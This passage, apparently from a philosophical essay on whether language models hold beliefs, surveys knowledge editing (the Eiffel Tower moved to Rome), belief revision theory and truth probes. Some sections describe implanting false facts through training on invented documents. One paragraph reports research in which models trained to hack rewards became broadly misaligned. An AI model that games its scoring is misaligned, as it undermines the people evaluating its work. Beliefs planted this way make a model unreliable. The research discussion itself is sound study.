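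Having two stores also allows a new kind of conflict. Suppose an agent notes that the café in Smallville has closed. The next day it has a free hour, and the program fails to select that note. The network has learned from millions of texts that cafés are good places to spend a free hour, so it plans a visit. If someone asked it directly about the café, the agent would find the note and say that the café had closed. Lewis's fragments would describe this agent as well as they described Ben, and it is no clearer whether the agent believes the café is open than whether Ben believed the bridge was open.

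## A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome

The agent in Smallville recorded the café's closing in its file, and the network's weights did not change. Researchers have also tried to change single facts in the weights. In the best-known case, Meng, Bau and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022).

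A person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would normally also believe that it is in Italy, that the nearest river is the Tiber, that a visitor from Berlin should travel to Rome to see it, and that it is no longer in Paris. She might miss one or two of these consequences, but if she missed them all, we would suspect that she had only learned to recite a sentence.

### Finding a fact and changing it

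Meng and colleagues first looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact. They used 1,000 statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle", left off the last word, and ran the model three times on each. In the first run they recorded its activations. In the second they added random noise to the activations for "The Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less probable. In the third they added the same noise but restored the recorded activations at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" became more probable, the restored activations carried information about the answer.

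On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single place in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues concluded that the model retrieves stored information about the Space Needle as soon as it has processed the name, and that attention heads later carry the relevant part to the end of the sentence.

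Their method of editing treats part of a middle layer as a look-up table. The subject's name produces a list of numbers, the key, and multiplying the key by the weights gives what the model recalls. In a toy version with two weights, a positive result could mean Paris and a negative one Rome. Let the weights be 3 and 1:

> Eiffel Tower, key (1, 2): (1 × 3) + (2 × 1) = 5
> Louvre, key (2, −1): (2 × 3) + (−1 × 1) = 5

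To move the tower, we subtract twice its key, (2, 4), from the weights, which become 1 and −3:

> Eiffel Tower: (1 × 1) + (2 × −3) = −5
> Louvre: (2 × 1) + (−1 × −3) = 5

The edit changed both weights, but the model still places the Louvre in Paris because the Louvre's key is at right angles to the tower's. For a landmark with a more similar key, such as (2, 1), the output would go from 7 to −1, and the model would place that landmark in Rome too. Real keys contain thousands of numbers, and Meng and colleagues use a formula to find the change that should disturb other facts least.

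They tested the method on 7,500 false facts. After the edit, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 100.0 per cent of cases, and in 96.4 per cent when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, the true answer was more probable than the false one in 75.4 per cent of cases, down from 78.1 per cent before the edit. So an edit can often change one fact in a network with distributed representations and leave facts about similar subjects nearly intact, which is part of what propositional modularity requires.

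### What followed from the edit

The edited model's output reflected some of the consequences of the tower being in Rome. On their project page, Meng and colleagues report that the model treated the tower as being in Rome when prompted about travelling there from Berlin, and suggested places in Rome when asked what was nearby. It also wrote that the tower was "right across from St Peter's Basilica in Rome, Italy". *Circuit-Diff* (2026) compared a model's internal features before and after the same edit, and found that features for Roman history, mythology and the Church had appeared while those for French history had disappeared.

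The edited model did not draw other consequences. According to *But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the edit worked only when the prompt included the words "Eiffel Tower". When a prompt started from Paris, the model still put the Eiffel Tower there. When a prompt started from Rome, the model wrote about the Colosseum, though this is weak evidence that the edit failed, since the Colosseum is worth mentioning wherever the tower is. Meng and colleagues had noted that their edits work in only one direction. GPT-3 similarly learned the invented facts about Daphne Barrington in only one direction.

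The post describes a similar problem with the French actress Danielle Darrieux. After an edit that made English her mother tongue, the model answered "English" when the prompt named her, but "French" when the prompt described her by one of her films. The edit is attached to the key that her name produces, and a description may not produce that key.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested such consequences on thousands of edits. For example, if an edit gives the singer Prince a new brother, Prince should become the brother's sibling, and Prince's mother should stay the same. They counted only edits that had worked and only questions whose original answers the model had known. Edits to the weights had average accuracies between 38 and 66 per cent. With Meng and colleagues' method, GPT-2 got 26.5 per cent of the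 logical consequences right, such as Prince being the new brother's sibling. It answered about 38 per cent of the two-step questions, which are similar to asking which river is nearest to the tower.

Edited models gave the old answer in only 20 to 27 per cent of the failures that Cohen and colleagues examined for this method. In the rest, they gave another wrong answer or none. The edits had often disturbed the consequences of the old fact without replacing them with those of the new one.

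*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used longer chains. In one example, an edit makes James Watt the creator of the film character WALL-E, and another moves the headquarters of Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. If asked where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters, the model should then answer Beijing. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, answered 40.5 per cent of such questions correctly before editing and 7.4 per cent afterwards, although it could recall all the separate facts in 84.6 per cent of cases. When it wrote out its steps, its score after editing rose to 19.9 per cent.

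These were small models, and the figures are weak evidence of how well today's models use what they learn in ordinary training. Even then, models could draw many of the consequences when the new fact was in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues got their best results by leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the fact. With this method, GPT-3 averaged between 78 and 90 per cent, depending on the set of facts.

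But imagining something is different from believing it. Chalmers lists supposition as a separate attitude, which we may adopt to find out what would follow. You can suppose that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and work out that it would be in Italy without believing either. So a system can draw the right consequences from a proposition it doesn't believe, and we need some other way to tell supposition from belief.

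### Facts that a model defends

One difference is that people defend what they believe and drop what they were only supposing. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model defends an implanted fact, how widely it applies the fact, and whether it represents the fact as it represents ordinary ones. They tried to implant 24 false facts in a version of Llama with 70 billion weights. One was that cakes bake best at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. They compared three methods: a persuasive prompt, a more recent method of editing weights, and further training on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true.

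To see how widely the model applied the false fact about cakes, the researchers asked it to write software for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The prompt and the documents usually led the model to apply the fact in such tasks, but editing the weights mostly did not.

The researchers then told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue against the false claim over four turns. The model often abandoned claims it had been given in a prompt, but it usually kept those it had learned from documents and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model trained in the same way, considered both temperatures in its written reasoning and acknowledged that 350°F was the common advice, but still chose 450°F. Making it reason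 for longer did not reliably change its answer.

Training on documents worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it. Elga and Rayo's tables could describe this model, with one row for solving problems and another for checking texts.

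The internal evidence was similar. A standard probe classified most facts implanted by prompts or documents as true. A stricter probe could still distinguish most implanted falsehoods from real facts, but not the most plausible ones that the model had learned from documents. Slocum and colleagues point out that the model may still believe a falsehood that the probe can distinguish from real facts. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have detected this.

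*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to accept whatever facts appear under a special tag in the prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the models still backed down when someone argued with them over several turns. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) cites evidence that training on invented documents damages a model's other abilities and makes its preferences less coherent.

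Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether an implanted attitude affected what models learned later. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in other ways too. Jose and Stastny trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, and the models went on to describe it favourably. But when further training taught them to hack rewards, they still became broadly misaligned. Presenting hacking as acceptable during that later training did prevent the misalignment. So the documents had changed what the models said about hacking but not what they learned from doing it, which questioning and debate could easily have failed to reveal.

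### How a rational believer would revise

The standard theory of how beliefs should change is known as AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It assumes that a believer's beliefs are logically closed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she can *expand* her beliefs by adding a sentence and everything that then follows. She can *contract* them by giving up a sentence, along with enough others that it no longer follows. To *revise* by a sentence p that conflicts with her beliefs, she first contracts to remove "not p" and then expands to add p. If K is her set of beliefs,

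> K * p = (K ÷ not p) + p.

The result should meet six conditions:

- It is logically closed.
- It contains p.
- It contains nothing that simply adding p to K would not have produced.
- If p was consistent with K, nothing in K is lost.
- It is consistent, unless p contradicts itself.
- Revising by a logically equivalent sentence gives the same result.

These conditions can leave more than one option open. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, ask what we should believe on learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Suppose Priya believes that Obama is American and Trudeau is Canadian, and takes it for granted that each man has exactly one of these two nationalities. She has to give up the belief that their nationalities differ, and there are two ways to do this while losing as little as possible:

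- She keeps "Obama is American" and suspends judgement about Trudeau. Adding the news makes both men American.
- She keeps "Trudeau is Canadian" and suspends judgement about Obama. Adding the news makes both men Canadian.

She could also keep only what the two options have in common and conclude that the men are either both American or both Canadian. All three results meet the conditions. AGM leaves the choice to a "selection function", which picks the options most worth keeping. Gärdenfors suggested keeping the beliefs that explain the most, but neither man's nationality explains more than the other's.

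### Belief bases

Revision doesn't require closed beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes belief bases, which are sets of sentences that are not logically closed. Sven Ove Hansson, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, did much to develop this alternative. A base can be a short list:

> The Eiffel Tower is in Paris.
> Paris is in France.
> Rome is in Italy.

The believer derives anything else when she needs it, without having to store it. If she replaces the first sentence with "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", she can derive that the tower is in Italy and can no longer derive that it is in France.

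Closed sets and bases can also give different results. Suppose you read that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then find out that the book is a novel and stop believing that she had any children. Later a reliable source tells you that she did have a child. In AGM, you then also regain the beliefs that she had a son and a daughter. Your closed set contained "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", which follows from her having a son, and in AGM you keep this conditional when you give up the belief that she had a son. If you had instead used a base that listed only the son and the daughter, you would have deleted both sentences and would now believe only that she had a child.

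Bases also suggest what went wrong with the Eiffel Tower edit. Suppose the list had a fourth sentence, "The most famous sight in Paris is the Eiffel Tower". Replacing only the first sentence would leave the tower in both cities, because the fourth still implies that it is in Paris. The edited model behaved in much the same way. It gained a new fact but kept some of what supported the old one, so the missing step was contraction. A model could take that step without having closed beliefs.

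Zhong and colleagues built something close to a belief base for language models. Their system, MeLLo, stores the new facts as a list of sentences instead of changing the weights. It breaks a question into steps, has the model answer each one, looks up the most relevant sentence on the list, and corrects the answer if the two conflict. With MeLLo, GPT-J answered 38.9 per cent of the questions about edited facts, about twice its best score after an edit to the weights. But when the list held the new facts for 3,000 questions at once, GPT-J's score with MeLLo fell to 14.2 per cent, probably in part because the right sentence was harder to find. A finite list doesn't have to be closed under consequence, but a thinker still has to find the right premises in it, as Cherniak's microbiologists had to in their separate files.

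### When there is no right answer

Hase and colleagues argue that researchers often can't say what an edited model *should* believe. Someone who learns that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome could conclude either that engineers moved it there or that it was always there. If they moved it, the model should still say that it opened in Paris in 1889. An edit comes with no source or conversation that would settle this. The consequences of more extreme edits are even harder to work out. If the moon were made of cheese, it's unclear whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and told the public it was rock.

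Degrees of belief can settle some of these cases. Suppose Priya had thought there was a 0.3 per cent chance that Trudeau was American and, independently, a 0.1 per cent chance that Obama was Canadian. Before the news, the probabilities were

> Both American: 0.999 × 0.003 ≈ 0.003
> Both Canadian: 0.001 × 0.997 ≈ 0.001

She should then be about 75 per cent confident that both are American. Someone who started with different probabilities should reach a different conclusion, so to judge whether a model has revised its beliefs rationally, we would have to know what else it believed. According to Hase and colleagues, no earlier work on editing had taken this into account.

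Even so, a model that says the tower is in Paris now has made a mistake, because on any reasonable reading of the edit it is no longer there. But Hase and colleagues also ask why a small adjustment to the weights should trigger whatever process a model has for revising its beliefs. The LessWrong post compares editing to brain surgery. If a surgeon implanted a belief in Anna and she failed to draw its consequences, we wouldn't conclude that her other beliefs had never combined.

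It is also unclear whether a model that puts the tower in two cities breaks any rule of rationality. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes irrational systems from arational ones, such as toasters, to which the rules don't apply. The paper argues that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. The states of a model trained only to predict text are defective only if they predict badly, so they aren't beliefs, though training that rewards truthful answers could turn them into beliefs. By this standard GPT-J had no beliefs to edit, while a chatbot might. The argument makes belief depend so heavily on training history that two models could have identical weights, and so behave identically, while only one of them had beliefs.

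### The case for explicit propositions

Soru (2026), in *Semantic Bayesian World Models*, attributes the problem to how language models store knowledge. Soru claims that if a system stores knowledge as statistical associations between strings of text, its beliefs can't be isolated and updated one at a time, and its confidence attaches to phrasings rather than propositions. Soru proposes giving each proposition a probability and an identifier that is the same in every language. If A entails B, the system must not give A a higher probability than B. A system that was 90 per cent sure an object was a cup but only 60 per cent sure it was a container would have to correct itself.

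In one of Soru's examples, a security camera detects someone with a box at the gate late in the evening. The system combines the local burglary rate with the courier's delivery hours and the household's record of its orders. If the household cancels its order, one stored probability changes, and the system recalculates how likely the visitor is to be a burglar.

The experiments don't support the claim that beliefs in a language model can't be isolated. Meng and colleagues changed single facts, and the changes mostly survived rewording. Slocum and colleagues' model applied what it had learned from documents to tasks that never mentioned it. But teaching the model took 40,000 documents, whereas an explicit store would need only one new line. Some evidence also suggests that a model's confidence attaches to particular phrasings. In the LessWrong post, an edit to what cheese is made from affected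 some cheeses, such as cheddar, but not "fromage", the French word for cheese. The models in that test had learned mostly from English, so today's models might do better.

An explicit store also needs a source for its probabilities. Priya couldn't work out from identifiers for Obama and Trudeau which of them was more likely to have an unexpected passport.

Soru concludes that language models can't reach superhuman intelligence unless they organise their knowledge in this way. The computer-checked proofs that AI systems now produce seem to count against this conclusion, though Soru could reply that the software that checks them works with explicit propositions.

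Soru says that a language model would refute the claim if, with nothing added, its degrees of belief stayed coherent under paraphrase and translation and it could pool them across everything a concept covers. To estimate how often a certain class of car has accidents, for example, it would have to count reports in any language that give only the car's model name. None of these experiments tests all of this. Hase and colleagues tested part of it by training a small network on artificial sentences and comparing its probabilities after an edit with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner, and the probabilities consistently diverged. People would fail Soru's test too, as Watson's first look at his bet showed, so a model could fail it and still have beliefs.

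## Probes that look for truth inside a model

Slocum and colleagues used a truth probe, among other tests, to check whether a model believed the falsehoods they had implanted. A truth probe is meant to detect from a model's activations whether the model takes a statement to be true. It has to work for statements about any subject, and people most want to use it when they don't know whether the statement is true.

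### Training a probe with labels

The simplest method starts from a list of statements that people have labelled true or false. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected about 6,000 on six topics, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Alan Turing invented the power loom" (false). The researcher runs each statement through the model and records the activations for the last word at one layer, because only the last word's activations can reflect the whole sentence. The probe receives only these activations and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe to give high numbers for true statements and low ones for false statements. To check that the probe has learned more than facts about particular topics, the researcher trains it on all the topics but one and tests it on the one left out.

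Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated this in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* with a LLaMA model and an extra set of statements about capitals. Their probes were right between 69 and 97 per cent of the time, depending on the topic and the layer.

The probe doesn't seem to create the distinction between true and false statements. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama model random weights and trained four kinds of probe on its activations for statements about animals. These probes did little or no better than chance at separating true statements from false ones, whereas probes on the trained model separated them perfectly.

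However, labels limit what a probe can learn. It learns to predict the labels, so it might respond to whether a statement agrees with textbooks rather than whether it is true, since the two match on almost any list of statements that people can label with confidence. Nobody can supply uncontroversial labels for contested claims such as "we are morally responsible for our choices".

### Searching without labels

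In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to use logic instead of labels. They turned each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two is right, so a probe for truth should give them probabilities that sum to one. The texts also differ in their last word. To hide this difference from the probe, they subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts.

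If p is the probe's output for "Yes" and q its output for "No", training tries to minimise

> loss = (p + q − 1)² + (the smaller of p and q)².

Here are four possible outputs for the question about cats:

| "Yes" (p) | "No" (q) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

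The first term penalises a probe that accepts both answers or rejects both. Without the second, a probe could score perfectly by giving 0.5 to everything. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) describes a similar loophole in tests of a model's own answers. If a test penalises only pairs that sum to more than one, a model that gives 0.1 to both a statement and its negation passes without committing to either.

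The search therefore has two rules of logic built in, that a statement and its negation can't both be true and that one of them must be. Because training selected the probe for following these rules, the fact that it follows them is no evidence that the model does. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the probe also can't measure how strongly the model believes something. Even if the model is 60 per cent sure that cats are mammals, the probe gets a lower loss by outputting 99 per cent.

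The loss is also the same if we swap p and q, so the method sorts answers into two groups without showing which group is true. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading was more accurate. They also suggest a way to decide without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one of them is false, so their conjunction is false too, and the group it falls into must be the false one. This adds a third piece of logic, and it works only if the model can evaluate conjunctions.

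Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the questions, the average accuracy was 71.2 per cent for the probes, 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, and 83.7 per cent for probes trained with labels. The logical requirement that the probabilities for the two halves of a pair sum to one may have contributed little to this result, since a method without it, which just looks for the direction in which the halves differ most, scored 70.1 per cent.

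### The trouble with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested their labelled probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negations were true, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. They then trained new probes, adding the plain versions of the same facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data.

| Layer | Plain facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after the extra training |
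|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

A probe that ignored "not" would be right about a negation only when it was wrong about the plain statement, which would give it a score below 20 per cent on negations. These probes scored higher than that but worse than guessing, so they had not learned to detect truth.

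It doesn't follow that the model had no representation of truth for them to find. Suppose a model has two relevant activations. The first is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second is 2 if the things mentioned belong together, like the earth and orbiting the sun, and −2 if they don't, whether or not the sentence contains "not". A probe that adds the two activations and treats a positive total as "true" gets these results:

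> The earth orbits the sun: 1 + 2 = 3
> The earth orbits the moon: −1 − 2 = −3
> The earth doesn't orbit the sun: −1 + 2 = 1
> The earth doesn't orbit the moon: 1 − 2 = −1

The probe classifies both plain statements correctly and both negations incorrectly, although the first activation alone would be enough to classify all four correctly. Training on plain statements does not favour the first activation over the alternatives. Negated examples would, but the 550 that Levinstein and Herrmann added were only about 3 per cent of the training set.

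Their probes trained without labels achieved a loss close to zero, yet they were right only 50 to 57 per cent of the time. At one layer, the probe had learned to detect the word "not". Its average output was 0.990 for plain statements and 0.012 for negated ones, though only about half of each were true.

### What else sums to one

A detector for the word "not" satisfies the consistency condition perfectly, because every pair has one sentence with the word and one without. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem is general. A probe can track any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, by outputting 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd. The two outputs always sum to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero.

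The theorem shows that such a probe would score perfectly, but it doesn't show that training would find one, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They gave a model film reviews to classify as positive or negative and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance, and many of them had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" instead. In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict what Alice thought of the film. This second result is less damaging because a model might reasonably have relied on Alice's opinion, unlike a random word, since the prompt introduced her as an expert whom everyone copies.

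According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two halves of a pair, and the search then finds the next most prominent difference, which may not be knowledge.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that a probe could find the property of being *true and commonly believed*, because the probability that a statement has this property and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed sum to one. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument requires the probe to detect one property in a statement and a different one in its negation. Most people have no opinion about the atomic number of scandium, so neither "Scandium has atomic number 21" nor its negation is both true and commonly believed. A probe for that property would output 0 for both and incur a loss of 1. The consistency condition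 therefore rules out some properties other than truth.

A requirement of logical consistency can't rule out the opinions of someone who is consistent and has a view on everything. Adding more logical requirements wouldn't help, because that person's opinions would meet them all. A language model has to track what many different people think to predict what they will write, so some of its representations may well be of such opinions. Farquhar and colleagues expect that future methods will also find it hard to distinguish what a model knows from what a character it is simulating knows.

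### Probes that cope with negation

Bao and colleagues blamed the negation failure on the model rather than the probe. They trained probes only on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. A probe passed on a topic if it was better than chance at scoring true negations above false ones.

| Model | Topics passed |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
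| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

With the most capable model, all four kinds of probe did better than chance on every topic, so the result didn't depend on which kind was used. That is a weak test, and a probe can rank statements correctly but put the cutoff between true and false in the wrong place, so these results aren't directly comparable with Levinstein and Herrmann's. But the trend across models is hard to explain if probes can only find superficial features.

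Bao and colleagues also trained probes on single statements and tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probes passed both tests, though on three of the topics they did noticeably better with "and" than with "or". *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes another probe that classified unambiguous truths and falsehoods with 94 per cent accuracy from the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B.

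### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

A year after their negation test, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions for counting a representation found by a probe as a belief (*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, 2024). A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that the representation is mostly right about things the model should know. Similarly, someone interpreting a stranger's language starts with things the stranger should know, such as whether it is raining, before moving on to harder topics such as monetary policy. Accuracy matters because we want a model's beliefs to help explain why it succeeds.

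*Coherence* means that the representation roughly obeys logic and the laws of probability, and classifies a statement the same way when we reword it. For example, it should classify "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way. The representation must also cover combinations of statements, so if it applies to "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should apply to the two joined by "and".

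*Uniformity* means one way of reading the representation works across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly for our convenience. If a model tracked truth in a different way for every subject, it might in some sense have beliefs, but it would have no single representation of truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports partial uniformity in models. Probes trained on factual truth fail to detect when a model is flattering its user, but training on all the types of truthfulness together produces a direction that works across them.

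*Use* means that the model relies on the representation when it produces its answer. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. Suppose it recommends the umbrella, and we then push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If it now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation the way Anna used her belief about umbrellas.

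Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested several language models against all four conditions. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the main stream of activations between layers and on single attention heads. In large models the probes were highly accurate, and shifting the activations along a probe's direction reliably changed the models' behavior. Training probes on varied data produced directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was the weakest of the four, and they call it "moderate". The results were especially encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes according to some standard theories of belief, such as a minimal form of functionalism.

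### How much logic coherence demands

Strict coherence would again require logical omniscience, because the laws of probability give every theorem a probability of one. Herrmann and Levinstein ask only that beliefs be consistent "or near enough", and note that people's beliefs are coherent enough that we can usefully apply the theory to them.

The condition works better when applied to degrees of belief than to beliefs. The historian's degrees of belief about her book were coherent even though her beliefs about it were inconsistent, so a test that required consistent beliefs would penalise her for being sensible.

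Another difficulty is that a test that compares statements in pairs can miss an inconsistency. It would have missed the one in Lewis's three beliefs about Princeton, because any two of them were consistent and only the three together were not. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tests pairs to measure how far a model's probabilities are from coherent ones. It acknowledges that passing on every pair doesn't show that a single set of probabilities could cover everything the model believes.

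Herrmann and Levinstein apply their coherence requirement to a representation, but part of their case for it concerns the whole system. They cite Davidson and Lewis, who held that nothing has beliefs unless its beliefs largely cohere, and they want to be able to describe a model as seeing the world in roughly one way. A representation could meet the requirement even if the whole system didn't. Slocum and colleagues' model, for example, used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve problems but called the law false when it checked a text. A probe might find a coherent set of verdicts in each setting and never reveal that the two sets conflict. The setting does affect what such probes find, since *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) showed that a probe's verdict on a sentence depends on related sentences that come before it. It is also possible for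 the system to be coherent when the representation isn't, if a model gave muddled verdicts on long sentences at one layer but sorted them out by writing down its steps.

A model's probabilities can be coherent even when the model holds conflicting views in different contexts. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) treats a language model as a mixture of several views of the world, each with its own probability. Suppose a model treats Nassau Street as running east–west in 70 per cent of contexts and as running some other way in the rest. Its probabilities, averaged over contexts, are 0.7 and 0.3, which sum to one. A person who was unsure about the street could have the same probabilities, but she would act on her uncertainty every time, while the model would act confidently on one view or the other.

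It seems better to require coherence only among the states we cite in an explanation, as with Lewis's choice of seat on the train. The model's belief in the inverse cube law has to cohere with the other beliefs it used to solve a problem, but not with what it says while checking a text.

### Whether the norms apply to models at all

Hofweber and colleagues ask why a language model *ought* to be coherent. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, so contradictory beliefs must misrepresent it somewhere. But a model trained only to predict text learns from the internet, which contradicts itself constantly, so an equally contradictory model might be predicting that text well.

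They argue that things change when developers train a model to be truthful. A mathematical result then applies to it, which the philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998. Suppose a model has a degree of belief of 0.6 in a statement and also 0.6 in its negation. We can measure its inaccuracy by squaring the distance of each number from the truth (1 if true, 0 if false) and adding the squares. One of the two is true and the other false, so the total is

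> (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52.

If both numbers were 0.5, the total would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, so the model would be closer to the truth whichever statement is true. Joyce showed that for any incoherent degrees of belief, there are coherent ones that are closer to the truth whatever the world is like. So a system that aims at truth has a reason to be coherent.

Hofweber and colleagues treat coherence as a norm of rationality, not as part of what a degree of belief is. On their account, a model could have a degree of belief of 0.6 in both a statement and its negation, and that would count against its rationality but not against its having beliefs. This fits people much better than a definition that requires coherence. But it also means that when a truthful chatbot contradicts itself, we can't always tell whether it is failing to meet the norm or still faithfully reproducing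 contradictions in the text it learned from. In a model trained on artificial text, the probabilities seemed to track how incoherent the text was.

### Coherence that the method didn't impose

If having beliefs required perfect coherence, people would have none. Herrmann and Levinstein don't require perfect coherence, but it remains unclear how much is enough. Moderate coherence in a model's activations is hard to compare with people's coherence, which we know about mostly from what they say and do. There is also a worry that if the condition is loose enough to include people, researchers may find belief in a model only because they built coherence into the search.

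The second half is right about Burns and colleagues' search, at least for negation. It doesn't apply to Bao and colleagues' results, because Bao's team trained its probes only on plain statements and then tested them on negations. Coherence can be far from perfect when researchers don't impose it. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), a Qwen model's own answers missed the rule for negation by 0.293 or 0.122, depending on how the researchers read its probabilities.

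But even labelled probes can be coherent without detecting beliefs. True statements are consistent with one another, so a probe that classified every statement on a list correctly would be coherent on that list, whatever it had detected in the model. The coherence test is therefore most informative where the model is wrong. If a model believes that cakes bake best at 450°F, a probe for belief should classify "cakes don't bake best at 450°F" as false and "cakes bake best above 400°F" as true. A probe that had only learned to predict what is true would classify the first as true and the second as false. Models with implanted falsehoods would be good subjects for this test.

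Coherence also doesn't show whether a model derived one verdict from another. A model might have judged "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" separately and happened to give them matching verdicts. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that probes for more complex combinations work better at later layers, as we would expect if a model judges the parts first and then combines them. We could get stronger evidence by pushing the activations for the first half of the conjunction towards false, leaving the second half alone, and checking whether the model's verdict on the whole changes.

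## Predicting a model's choices from a single degree of belief

Researchers use probes to look for beliefs inside a network, but they can also ignore the inside and ask whether attributing beliefs to a system helps predict its behavior. In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) quotes Dennett's example of a chess program. The designer of a rival program had complained to Dennett that "it thinks it should get its queen out early." Opponents could usually count on chasing the queen around the board, although that rule was not written anywhere in the program.

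### The intentional stance

Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics to calculate what its circuits will do. From the design stance, we read the program and work out what it does when it runs properly. From the intentional stance, we assume that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and chooses sensibly, so we look for the best move. Only the intentional stance is much use to someone playing against the computer.

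On Dennett's view, a form of interpretationism, a system has beliefs if its behaviour is hard to predict from the physical and design stances but follows a pattern that the intentional stance captures simply and fairly accurately (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He accepts that a good enough chess computer would have beliefs. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) judge explanations that cite beliefs and desires by how accurate they are, how many kinds of situation they cover and how easily they yield predictions. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground doesn't help us predict when it will want to. If we say that a friend wants coffee and believes the café sells it, we can predict that she will go there, that she won't want a fifth cup, and that she may go back tomorrow.

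Dispositionalists also look to what a system is inclined to do, so they face the objection that a belief leads to no particular behaviour on its own, as the example of Anna's umbrella showed. Most of them now accept that the relevant dispositions depend on other beliefs and desires, and they include dispositions to feel and think as well as to act. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel gives the example of believing that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this is disposed to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, recoil at the sight of them, and think less of a friend's taste on seeing him in a pair.

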